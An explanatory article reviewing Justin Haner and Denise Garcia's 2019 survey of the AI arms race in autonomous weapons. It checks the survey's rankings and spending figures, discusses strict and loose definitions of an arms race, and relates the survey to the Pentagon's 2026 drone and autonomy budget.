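# Justin Haner on the AI Arms Race and Autonomous Weapons

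## Justin Haner's work and the weapons he wrote about

Justin Haner is an American political scientist at Brown University who studies war, international law and international organisations. His published research on artificial intelligence amounts to one seven-page article, which he wrote as a doctoral student with Denise Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University. In *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, Haner and Garcia (2019) ranked the leading developers of autonomous weapons, called their competition an arms race and asked for international limits. They expected the weapons to spread quickly and to help terrorists and authoritarian rulers, and they complained that the technology was advancing "without sufficient public debate or accountability". The article is worth reading because it put figures on a competition that people more often describe in general terms, and because its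 figures and forecasts are now old enough to check.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Diplomats call these weapons autonomous weapons systems (AWS) or lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and campaigners call them "killer robots".

One example is a South Korean sentry gun, the Super aEgis II. In *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, a Spanish-language summary of the article of the same title, Díaz (2021) describes it as a long-range turret that can detect, track and attack targets by itself. Its manufacturer, DoDAAM, has sold it to the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. In autonomous use, a soldier chooses where the turret stands and switches it on. Its sensors then scan the ground. When the software classifies a moving shape as a target, the mount turns to follow it and the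 gun fires, without anyone having to look at the person in its sights.

A remotely piloted drone needs a working radio link so that a pilot elsewhere can watch the video feed, pick the target and release the weapon. An autonomous weapon can in theory operate without a constant link, which is a large part of its military appeal. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that these weapons can operate where the signal drops out or where commanders would rather not send people.

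The difference lies in the software and the orders, and it hardly shows from the outside. The Korean turret would no longer fit the definition if an operator had to approve each shot, even though the hardware would be the same. The definition doesn't strictly require AI either, since a gun wired to a simple motion sensor would qualify. AI matters because it could let a weapon pick out targets in places much busier than an empty strip of border. Autonomous weapons are therefore hard to count. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, complain that after years of debate it often remains unclear which technologies people mean by the term and what those technologies can do. Anyone who ranks countries by their progress in the field, including Haner and Garcia, faces the same problem.

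When their article came out, governments had been discussing such weapons for five years without agreeing on a treaty. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. For most of the decade after the first debate, formal discussion stayed inside the convention's expert groups, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a proposal, as CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* points out. In 2019 the experts agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. By then, according to Díaz, at least 28 states had asked for a ban.

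### The two authors

Before he wrote about autonomous weapons, Haner served as a US infantry officer from 2012 to 2016, according to his CV. In South Korea he led a rapid response unit of 44 American and Korean soldiers based 16 miles south of the Demilitarized Zone that separates the two Koreas, then helped run a multinational honour guard in Seoul. During his service he also taught classes on heavy weapons. He left as a captain and returned for a doctorate to Northeastern, where he had been an undergraduate.

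Haner did most of his work on AI in 2018 and 2019, while he was a research assistant at Northeastern compiling and analysing data on autonomous weapons and the lethal uses of AI. In August 2018 he presented a paper on lethal AI systems at an American Political Science Association meeting. The article presumably grew out of both the job and the paper. He finished his doctorate in 2023 and moved to Brown in 2024. The byline of a July 2026 article still lists him as a research fellow at Brown's Watson School for International and Public Affairs (called the Watson Institute when he arrived). His CV lists the appointment as 2024 to 2026, so it should end around the end of this year unless Brown has renewed it.

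Garcia is a professor of political science and international affairs. From 2017 to 2022 she sat on the International Panel for the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers that advised on the Geneva talks. Northeastern Global News' *Military AI* reports this in an interview about her later book, *The AI Military Race*. The book draws on what she saw of the negotiations as a participant and observer over about a decade. She wrote it alone, so its positions should not be attributed to Haner.

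Haner put a supplement on his website about Japan, Israel and India, which the journal's word limit had kept out of the article, and gave a public talk on AI and data in November 2020. He has since moved on from the subject, and his CV lists no later publication on autonomous weapons. An older version of the CV lists autonomous weapons among his fields of expertise, but his Watson Institute profile now gives his interests as international law, security, UN reform and computational text analysis. The profile's description of his research still mentions AI-enhanced weapons.

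According to the same profile, Haner studies "the transformative power that international law and organizations can have" on security problems. This idea connects all this work. He has looked for that power in cybersecurity and in four centuries of treaties, and he now campaigns at the UN to extend it. The 2019 article's appeal for international limits therefore came from someone with a general theory that such limits work.

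### Botnets

A botnet is a group of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls as a network, often without the owners noticing. Criminals use botnets to send spam, guess passwords and knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and some governments have used them against foreign targets.

Haner's first contribution here was to *Zero Botnets*, a Council on Foreign Relations report in which Healey and Knake (2018) thank him for making sense of data from Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks botnets. In 2021, Haner and Robert Knake, a former director for cybersecurity policy at the US National Security Council, published a study in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*. Haner built the study's dataset of ten million data points on malware and traffic-flooding attacks in 191 countries, and they tested which national policies were associated with better security.

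According to Haner's research page, *Organizing Peace*, technical measures such as patching software, securing servers and preventing "spoofing" (faking the address that traffic comes from) consistently worked better than attempts to educate citizens. Haner and Knake also found that countries that restrict internet freedom and favour digital isolation, such as China and Russia, were significantly less secure than countries that favour openness and work with others. They concluded that China's plans to reshape the internet abroad would make both China and the rest of the world less safe, and recommended technical solutions that states adopt together.

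The finding about technical measures is easy to believe, because there is a plain mechanism behind it. In Finland, Healey and Knake report, internet providers notify the owners of infected machines and quarantine the machines if necessary, and the country consistently has one of the lowest infection rates in the developed world. (Japan set up a national clean-up centre in 2008 and still had a significant problem ten years later, so a programme alone guarantees little.)

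The finding about isolation is weaker as a claim about cause. A country that censors the internet may also have a lot of pirated, unpatched software, and the piracy could be what lets the malware in. Haner and Knake considered piracy, but countries like China and Finland differ in more ways than any dataset can control for. On wealth, the 2021 study found richer countries more vulnerable than poorer ones, whereas the 2018 report described infection rates as very low in the poorest countries, high in developing ones and low again in developed ones. Different measures of vulnerability might explain the difference.

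### Four centuries of treaties

For his dissertation, also called *Organizing Peace*, Haner trained a machine-learning system to classify 79,287 treaties by topic, signatories and several other measures. The treaties were signed from 1648 to 2022 and contain more than 200 million words. He compares the result to a fossil record because the treaties from each period show what governments were busy with at the time.

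In the 17th and 18th centuries, states signed an average of 19.7 treaties a year. Many dealt with conquest, colonies and peace terms, and 67% followed a war. In the 21st century the average is 910.4 a year, about 46 times as many, and states conclude well over 99% of them peacefully. It took 289 years to reach the first 20,000 treaties and only 40 more to reach the next 20,000. Most of the growth is in routine matters. Haner counts over 12,000 agreements on trade and resources, more than 1,300 on land borders and 700 on postal services.

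Haner argues that a border treaty removes something to fight about, and a shipping or telecommunications treaty gives two governments a routine reason to deal with each other. He thinks tens of thousands of these agreements have together turned most competition between states into trade wars and "gray-zone" conflict, meaning hostile acts short of open war. The American Political Science Association's international security section gave the dissertation its Kenneth Waltz award for 2024. The award recognizes originality, rigour and significance for scholarly or policy debate, according to the Watson Institute's *Watson Postdoctoral Fellow Justin Haner awarded 2024 Kenneth Waltz Outstanding Dissertation Award* (2024).

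The counts show that treaty-making rose sharply, but not that it caused peace. Peace also makes treaties easier to sign, and the same centuries brought many new states, much more trade and, at the end, nuclear weapons. *Peace Rules!* (Eslava, Esteves and Rohner, 2025) tests whether treaties cause peace, using data for 1850 to 2014. It relies on worldwide surges in treaty-making, which affect some pairs of countries more than others. Because a surge comes from outside the pair, the two countries' own good relations are a less likely explanation for the treaties they sign during it. The surges promoted peace between countries of unequal strength, and so protected small states from wars with greater powers.

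That supports Haner, within limits. It applies less to rivals of similar power, such as the United States and China, which matter most for autonomous weapons. A limit on weapons is also harder to agree on than a postal service. Both sides benefit from a postal service immediately, while an arms treaty requires each to give something up and trust that the other has done the same.

The subtitle of Haner's dissertation refers to the "decline of war." The review article *Is War in Decline?* concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945 but that war in general has not necessarily declined. It adds that international norms and laws have done much to change how people discuss and present war, which is a more modest achievement than stopping it. The subtitle is also harder to defend now that Haner himself points out that 2025 had the most armed conflicts since the Second World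 War. He can hold both views if the decline refers to open war between states and the record refers to conflicts of every kind, though that makes the thesis narrower than the subtitle.

### The campaign to review the UN Charter

Haner is an advocate as well as a researcher. He works with several groups that want to reform the UN, and the summer issue of Citizens for Global Solutions' *Mondial* (2024), a world federalist journal, lists him as senior editor. World federalists want a democratic federation of the world's countries, which places him among the more ambitious voices in the debate on international institutions.

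His latest article, *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (Haner, 2026), belongs to this campaign. It starts from a bargain made at the UN's founding conference in San Francisco in 1945. Five countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, China, France and the United Kingdom) got permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions. Smaller countries objected but accepted this on the understanding that a conference would review the arrangement within ten years, and the procedure was written into the Charter as Article 109. Eighty-one years later, that conference has still not met. Haner blames the veto for much of the Council's failure to keep the peace, because permanent members use it to shield themselves and their allies when they wage illegal wars.

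Article 109 is attractive because the five permanent members of the Security Council cannot stop a review from starting. Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call the conference, no veto applies to the call or to the proceedings, and each of the 193 member states has one vote. Haner sees support building. He reports that 148 countries called for UN reform at the General Assembly in September 2025, and that Kazakhstan and The Gambia formally endorsed Article 109 there. But calling for some kind of reform is easy for a government, and most of the 148 have yet to ask for this conference, though Brazil, India and South Africa have jointly urged it.

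The larger obstacle is that the five permanent members would still have to ratify an amended Charter, as Haner acknowledges. A review could embarrass them and show how isolated they are, but it could not remove the veto without their consent. He responds that the global majority is tired of waiting for permission, which may well be true but does not change the ratification rule.

The article does not discuss AI or autonomous weapons, nor does Haner extend his criticism of the veto to the Geneva talks in it. The criticism would easily apply there, because the consensus rule gives every participating state the blocking power that the UN Charter reserves for five.

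## The 2019 survey of the leading developers

Haner and Garcia judged each competitor on three criteria: its specific efforts to build autonomous weapons, its record and capacity in advanced weapons hardware, and the AI expertise it could draw on. These criteria are sensible because an autonomous weapon needs both a machine and software, and a country that is good at both may still choose not to combine them. They named the top competitors, in order, as the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union.

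Díaz lists the criteria in her summary but mentions no weights or formula for combining them. Without a formula, the order reflects the judgement of two informed people, and another analyst could reach a different order from the same facts. If AI expertise counted most, the EU would rank near the top and Russia at the bottom. South Korea could arguably take Russia's place if the test were having a weapon on sale that can already fire by itself. The United States' first place is about the only position that would stay the same under most weightings.

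The kind of evidence also varies by competitor. The case for the United States rests mostly on money, Russia's on an announced plan, South Korea's on a product, and the EU's on a large research output and a budget that its members had not yet pooled. It is hard to compare a plan with a product.

Díaz is the source for most of the country figures, and some of her units cannot be right. She gives Russia a 2021 budget of $346 billion for military robots, which is more than she gives for China's entire defence budget, so she presumably means million. She puts the growth in China's drone budget at $4.5 million, where she presumably means billion. She also ranks both the United States and the EU first in AI publications and in AI researchers, perhaps because one comparison covered only individual countries and the other included the EU. Given these problems, the figures can only support arguments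 based on large differences between competitors.

### The $18 billion for American autonomy

According to Díaz, the American defence budget exceeded those of the other four competitors combined. Autonomy had been a key part of US security strategy since 2012, and the country had the most AI companies and patents. She considers it a handicap that only 25% of Americans trusted AI and that some technology firms refused to do military work. She reports American investment in autonomous weapons of $4 billion by 2010 and $18 billion by 2020.

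The $18 billion figure almost certainly referred originally to the Third Offset, an umbrella programme the Pentagon announced in 2014 to keep a military lead over China and Russia through many kinds of new technology. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for the programme for fiscal year 2017 and $18 billion over five years. More than $6 billion of the money was secret, and over $3 billion was for strike weapons and air combat, including upgrades to existing weapons. In June 2016 the defence journalist Sandra Erwin cited an analysis of the same $18 billion by the data firm Govini, which found that most of the capabilities fell into target tracking, guidance and navigation, long-range missiles, directed energy (mainly lasers) and hypersonic weapons. Some of this work involves autonomy, especially target tracking, but other parts, such as hypersonic missiles, don't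 require weapons that choose their own targets.

The way the programme was promoted and reported may explain why people treated the whole sum as money for autonomy. Its main promoter was Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he told an audience in Brussels that AI and autonomy would be its "technological sauce". He also said that humans would always make the decisions on lethal force, though he allowed that in missile defence a machine would have to sort out 60 incoming missiles. TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (2016), a repost of a New York Times article from that October, reports that the Pentagon was spending $18 billion over three years on technologies that "included those needed for autonomous weapons". Three years from then would end in late 2019, and a reader who missed the word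 "included" would arrive at roughly the figure in the 2019 article.

The Third Offset is by far the most likely origin of Haner and Garcia's figure, because the sum is identical and the end date nearly so, though they may have used a different source. *Pentagon Seeks $12-$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research* (Conn, 2015) had already described an early version of the request as money for AI weapons, although the Reuters report it quoted referred to war games, experiments and new technologies in general.

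The share of the $18 billion meant for autonomy is unknown, partly because a third of the money was secret. The nearest category mentioned in the New York Times article is "human-machine combat teaming", at $3 billion over five years. Katherine Blakeley, a budget analyst, defined the programme as a whole more strictly. She told Federal News Radio, in *DoD Is Setting up the Third Offset for the Next President*, that only about $1 billion of that year's defence budget went to the few categories central to the strategy.

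A year after the article, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) published a better estimate in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a Georgetown University study. They searched the Pentagon's public budget documents for words connected with autonomy and AI. The search covered basic, applied and advanced research, which the documents divide into 2,312 small components. Of these, 789 concerned autonomy and 287 concerned AI, with a large overlap. They then added up the money in three ways. The first counts only the matching components, the second counts the full cost of every large programme whose description matches, and the third adds to the second any matching projects and components found elsewhere. For fiscal years 2018 to 2020, the autonomy totals were $15.5 billion, $14.3 billion and $23.4 billion respectively.

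The $18 billion figure is, by coincidence, reasonable for three years of American research with some connection to autonomy, but this doesn't show that the money was for autonomous weapons. The search terms included "algorithm", "predictive" and "human-machine interface", so much of the research could have been for supply trucks, maintenance or software that sorts intelligence reports. Less than a third of the autonomy funding was also for AI. Konaev and colleagues cite a Pentagon request of $1.7 billion for autonomy and $800 million for AI in fiscal 2021. Over three years, $18 billion would be $6 billion a year, more than twice that combined request.

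The Georgetown totals could also be too low, because they leave out secret programmes and the later stages in which the military develops and buys finished weapons. Konaev and colleagues advise treating their sums more as a sign of priorities than as a record of spending. The United States was very probably the biggest spender on autonomous weapons in 2019, but nobody outside the government could say by how much.

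The same problem with definitions makes the article's global spending forecast hard to check. Haner and Garcia expected military spending on autonomous weapons and AI to reach $16 to $18 billion by 2025, according to Díaz. eWeek's *Military AI Market to Hit $35B by 2035* (2025) puts military AI spending at $13.57 billion in 2023 and $15.30 billion in 2024. Growth at the same rate would bring 2025 spending to about $17.3 billion, within the predicted range. Annahar's *Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that most studies estimate the current market at $10 to $15 billion, which would make the forecast slightly too high.

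That looks like a good forecast, but I would not lean on it, because the market estimates are themselves doubtful.

Harici, citing a New York Times report, puts the US government's 2026 request for autonomous systems at over $13 billion. If Annahar's range were complete, that request alone would make up most of the world market. The analysts who produce these estimates evidently leave out much of what governments pay for.

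### China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union

China came second because of its momentum. Díaz reports that it published twice as many AI papers as the United States from 2011 to 2015, and that its AI projects attracted about 60% of the world's funding from 2013 to 2018. The government presses companies to share their technology with the state, and 70% of the public approved of the use of AI. But China had only a fifth as many talented AI researchers as the United States or Europe. Díaz describes $250 billion as the annual budget of the Chinese weapons industry. The University of Washington's *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons*, which also cites the 2019 article, gives it as the country's defence budget, which is much more plausible.

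Papers and investment are signs of potential but weak evidence about weapons. In a study of Chinese military AI, Kania (2020) cautions that a weapon can be uncrewed and partly automatic while greater autonomy remains "elusive". She also notes that China's Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, had not yet published a strategy for military AI. Ranking China second still looks right in 2026. The best American models remain some months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which Haner and Garcia took seriously, has four years left.

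Russia's place among the leading developers is the hardest to justify. Díaz puts its military AI spending at $12.5 million and calls this 0.01% of the American AI budget. (That would imply an American budget of $125 billion. Measured against the $18 billion, it is about 0.07%.) Sanctions may also have limited its defence budget. But Díaz reports that Russia expected to take humans out of decisions, did not plan to follow any international rules on autonomous weapons, and wanted 30% of its combat power to be partly or fully autonomous by 2030. Russia also had some hardware. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) uses the Russian Arena, a device that protects a tank by shooting down incoming rockets, to illustrate a class of systems.

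The 30% target is a poor forecast because it is hard to check. Combat power has no agreed unit, and "partly autonomous" could cover almost anything with a computer in it. The University of Washington paper describes the same plan as one to "roboticize" the forces, and a robot can be entirely remote-controlled. Russia has used huge numbers of drones in Ukraine since 2022, but most have had a human pilot or flown to preset coordinates. Russia could plausibly announce in 2030 that it had reached 30% even if few of its weapons chose their own targets.

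South Korea's claim to be a leading developer is narrower and more solid, because it led the world in autonomous sentry guns and its Super aEgis II already had foreign buyers. Díaz reports that it has the world's highest concentration of robots, about $1 billion for AI research, 70,000 AI patents, more than 2,000 AI experts and a defence budget of $41 billion. It also has an unusually practical motive, since slower population growth leaves gaps in the army that machines could fill.

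Only 17% of South Koreans trusted AI, a lower share than in the United States, yet South Korea was the one exporting an autonomous gun. Public trust therefore seems a poor predictor of which countries will build these weapons, although the survey's country profiles give it some prominence. Soliman (2025) places South Korea among the "middle powers" in military AI, with Turkey, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. That category suits a country with one outstanding speciality better than a rank just behind Russia does.

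The EU came last of the five, but Haner and Garcia's forecast for it was the most ambitious. They thought it could become the dominant competitor if its members pooled their expertise through the new European Defence Fund. Díaz gives the EU the world's second-largest defence budget, at $281 billion, and 425,000 AI publications and 233,000 AI patents. France, Germany, Sweden, Italy and the United Kingdom were all working on military robots with some autonomy.

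This has not happened. The United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020, a few months after the article appeared, so the EU lost one of the five national programmes. The fund opened in 2021 with about €8 billion for seven years, or just over €1 billion a year, which is well under 1% of members' existing defence spending. Lappas (2025), in *Adapting not emulating*, finds that the EU still has few ways to fund disruptive military technology and weaker links than the United States between civilian inventors and the armed forces. In a briefing, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) discusses the global AI arms race as one between China, Russia and the United States, and cites a parliamentary committee's warning that the EU could fall behind in AI.

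The forecast was conditional, and the condition was not met. But there were already good reasons to doubt the condition in 2019. The EU has no army of its own to order the weapons, and no one had the power to spend the combined budgets of its 28 governments. Austria was campaigning against the weapons, and the European Parliament wanted humans to keep control of lethal decisions.

### Producers outside the top five

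Two other surveys from the same period took different approaches. SIPRI built a dataset of military systems, sorted them by what they do, and mapped the countries that have air defences, tank protection systems and sentry weapons with autonomous functions. The dataset lists individual weapons, so readers can look one up and dispute its inclusion. Konaev and colleagues cite a count of at least 154 weapon systems worldwide that use autonomous functions in some part of targeting. A dataset of existing systems is a poor guide to what countries will build next, so SIPRI's companion study, *Mapping the Innovation*, looks at government research in the ten largest arms-producing countries.

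PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, published a report in April 2019, a few months before Haner and Garcia. PAX treats autonomy as a continuum, from simple automation to weapons with no human role, and worries about a gradual slide along it. The report also traces the links between armed forces, technology companies and universities, but does not claim to be exhaustive. Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race*, which previewed the report, lists the leading countries as the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea. Haner and Garcia's list is nearly the same if one splits the EU of 2019 into its main military powers, the main difference being that theirs omits Israel.

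Israel's absence from the top five is the survey's most obvious gap. Kreps (2021) lists Israel alongside the United States, Russia and China as a pioneer of military AI, and cites Iron Dome, a missile defence system that uses AI to detect rockets heading for civilians or military sites. Israel also had one of the longest records on the survey's criterion of specific efforts to build autonomous weapons, having sold the Harpy since the 1990s. The Harpy is a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the radar without human approval.

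Haner covered Israel in his online supplement, which *Organizing Peace* lists as *The Dark Horses in the Lethal AI Arms Race*. The journal's word limit explains why the article has only five entries, but not why Israel wasn't one of them. Israel already had weapons in service, so it would have been a more natural choice than the European Union, whose members disagreed about whether to build any.

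Neither the article's top five nor the supplement includes Turkey. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator, had been used in fighting in Libya in 2020. Whether they picked their own targets there remains unclear. Turkey would have been a reasonable, though not yet obvious, candidate for the supplement in 2019.

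Ukraine was a much less likely candidate, since in 2019 it had a small defence budget and no great reputation in AI. It would have done badly on all three criteria. After Russia's full-scale invasion it began to make millions of drones, including some that can finish an attack by themselves when jamming cuts the pilot's signal. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes rapid deployment of AI in weapons as well as rapid development. Haner and Garcia's method was limited to the capacity to develop such weapons in peacetime, and could not measure how quickly a country learns when it is fighting for survival.

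## Whether military AI is an arms race

Haner and Garcia's claim is most convincing for the largest powers. The United States had the Third Offset strategy, China had its 2030 plan for AI, and Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. Each government could cite the others' plans to justify its own. The Geneva talks had produced no binding rules, and voters had little say. According to Díaz, 61% of people in more than twenty countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons, while governments spent billions of dollars in tax money on them every year.

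An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up weapons unusually fast in response to each other, so showing that several countries are spending at once isn't enough. Díaz gives many spending figures but almost nothing about one country reacting to another. Her closest example is that Russia was trying to match China's military spending, and those two are more partners than rivals. Neither her summary nor Haner and Garcia's abstract defines an arms race. The abstract refers to "this arms race" and names the top competitors.

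Some of the five were plainly not racing each other. South Korea had a shortage of soldiers and a hostile neighbour, and would have had enough reason to build sentry guns even if the EU had built nothing. The claim that there is an arms race depends on the United States and its two main rivals.

### Strict and loose definitions

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, makes the best-known case against the label. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he applies a definition that Michael Wallace, a scholar of arms races, proposed in 1979. Under this definition, two or more countries are in an arms race when military competition between them, rather than domestic pressure, makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. The countries must also be roughly comparable in power, and their foreign and defence policies must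 depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 to 25%.

Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about power and interdependence, but he rejects the label "arms race" because spending on military AI is too low. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of over $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at about 1% and still thought that countries were competing to adopt a technology rather than racing to arm.

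Other definitions are looser. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) describes arms races as "interactive competitions between rival states" that build up particular weapons, technologies or personnel over time, with no minimum speed. American and Chinese work on autonomous weapons would probably fit this definition, and so would much ordinary military modernisation.

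Haner and Garcia could reasonably adopt the loose definition, but it would make it harder to support the Defense One essay's warning that arms races make war more likely and more violent. That danger is the main reason to care whether an arms race is happening. Wallace used the strict definition when he studied the link between arms races and escalation, and a finding about countries whose military budgets grow by 15% a year doesn't automatically apply to countries that are each buying some new drones.

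### Testing the $18 billion

The article's best-known figure, the $18 billion for American autonomy, falls far short of Wallace's threshold. The money most likely belonged to the Third Offset, a five-year plan, so it comes to $3.6 billion a year. That is about 0.5% of the defence budget, using Scharre's figure of $700 billion.

Even if the average of $3.6 billion a year had all been for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had added it to the budget in a single year, total spending would have grown by only half a percent. Growth of 10% would have taken $70 billion, about nineteen times as much. Adding the full five-year total of $18 billion in one year would have raised spending by only 2.6%. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have planned for much growth within the programme either, since its first-year request matched the five-year average.

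Díaz's figures suggest a faster rise, from $4 billion in 2010 to $18 billion in 2020, or about 16% a year. That would be fast enough to pass Wallace's test, but the test applies to total military spending, not to one kind of weapon, and spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base. The two sums also probably don't cover the same things.

Wallace's test could miss an arms race in cheap autonomous drones. It suits battleships and nuclear missiles, which are so expensive that a race to build them visibly raises national spending. Two countries could stockpile drones, each in direct response to the other, and barely change their total spending. Scharre notes that scholars also look for unusually rapid growth in military forces. A count of weapons would be a fairer test for drones, but neither the United States nor China publishes one.

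### Objections to the phrase

Several critics object that AI is not a weapon. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Defense One (2018) made the same point a year before Haner and Garcia's article, listing logistics, maintenance and video analysis among the likely military uses. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019), which introduces a set of expert essays, calls the comparison with the nuclear arms race misleading because AI is many technologies and most of its uses are probably not military. CEPA, a think tank, adds that profit drives the competition and that the leading companies are not building weapons. If so, the competition also does not meet Wallace's condition about its cause.

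This objection works against the phrase "AI arms race" but is much weaker against a claim about autonomous weapons, which are arms. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, distinguishes several meanings of the phrase in *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019). A similar distinction would have helped Haner and Garcia, because they were writing about one class of weapon, but much of their evidence (research papers, patents, numbers of AI experts) measures competition between whole economies.

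Other critics think the phrase does harm. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, call the framing "both wrong and counterproductive". They argue that it is unclear what winning would mean, because machine learning is a set of tools with uses ranging from recognising objects to composing symphonies. They also think the framing makes it harder for the United States and China to share data and software, or to work together on problems such as pandemics and disaster relief. They want official talks on AI in nuclear command and control, modelled on Cold War arms control.

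Pascal and Hwang were responding to people who wanted the United States to win the AI arms race. They open with Andrew Yang, a presidential candidate who had just warned in a debate that America might be losing that race to China. They don't oppose military AI, and they think outpacing rivals in it is worth the investment for the United States.

Haner and Garcia can reply that they used the phrase to argue for ending the race with a ban. They hoped the EU would take the lead because they expected no action from Washington. The phrase was also already established. In 2015 AI and robotics researchers had warned in an open letter that the key question was "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". The Future of Life Institute (2017), which campaigns on the risks of AI, promoted a principle that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. In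 2019 PAX asked whether the arms race had already begun.

That reply is good but incomplete, because an author can't control how others use a phrase. Someone who hears that there is a race may conclude that it should stop, or that their own side should speed up. The Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, reports that by 2026 many members of the American national security elite believed they were in a race and had to win it. Scharre advises governments to avoid the phrase for this reason. Still, campaigners' choice of words probably had little influence on the Pentagon's plans, since generals have had more pressing reasons to want drones since 2022.

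### The build-up of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon is now seeking far more than the $3.6 billion a year of the Third Offset. In April 2026 it requested $75 billion for drones and defences against them in fiscal year 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that this would be the Pentagon's largest investment in these technologies to date. It is 5% of the total $1.5 trillion request, about ten times the share that the $18 billion represented.

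Most of the money, $54.6 billion, was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as the replacement for an earlier drone programme, Replicator. The group had only $225.9 million the year before, but much of this more than 200-fold increase is bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" money for all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, which other parts of the military would previously have paid for. A fairer comparison is with the 2026 request for autonomous systems, which Harici put at over $13 billion. By that measure the rise is roughly fourfold, if the two totals cover similar things. Many of the drones will also have human pilots, so the $54.6 billion is an upper limit on spending for autonomous weapons, and the actual amount is probably much lower.

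The total matters more for Wallace's test. The $1.5 trillion request was 42% larger than the 2026 budget, far above even his upper range. But the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), shows that $350 billion of it was "mandatory" money. Congress would have to pass that part through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate approve it. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* treats the DAWG money as part of this $350 billion, which makes the DAWG money unusually insecure. By June, Novelly (2026) was reporting in *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* that the senators responsible for the budget doubted such a bill would pass.

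Without the $350 billion, the request would be $1.15 trillion. That is about 9% more than the 2026 budget before adjusting for inflation, just under Wallace's 10%. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended almost exactly what the administration had requested for the accounts it covers. It also moved nearly $69 billion of items from the one-time request into ordinary annual funding and listed drones among its priorities. The committee calls this the largest annual defence investment in American history, adjusted for inflation, and notes that it is 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

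The Pentagon also plans to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials in charge plan to consult Congress on the command's legal powers by the end of December, send the president their choice of commander by 7 January and begin operations by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act. They described the command's mission as building affordable unmanned forces quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States.

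American officials now justify much of this by pointing to rivals. The Senate committee cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. When Hegseth put one manager in charge of almost all drone programmes in July, Breaking Defense reported that the aim was to keep pace with adversaries. The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) is about "Military AI Dominance". According to the Cipher Brief, the United States cited competition with China and Russia when it declined to support a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

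Hegseth gave a different main reason for the new command. In a speech covered in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting, and pointed to Ukraine, where success depends on adapting quickly. An army might modernise by learning from another country's war even if it had no rival. In practice, modernising is hard to separate from competing with rivals, because the Pentagon would care less about the lesson from Ukraine if it had no potential enemies.

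The evidence about China is thinner. Its official defence budget has recently grown by about 7% a year with inflation close to zero, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but slower than his arms races. Outside estimates of the total are higher, and China publishes no figure for autonomous weapons. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it displayed uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles and ground robots, but a parade can't show whether a machine chooses its own targets. In 2020 Kania found Chinese military scientists starting to debate the safety and legality of such systems. The Future of Life Institute has recorded calls from within the Chinese government to avoid an AI arms race. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, found that policymakers in both countries increasingly treat AI as a strategic rivalry, and that this affects budgets and military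 planning.

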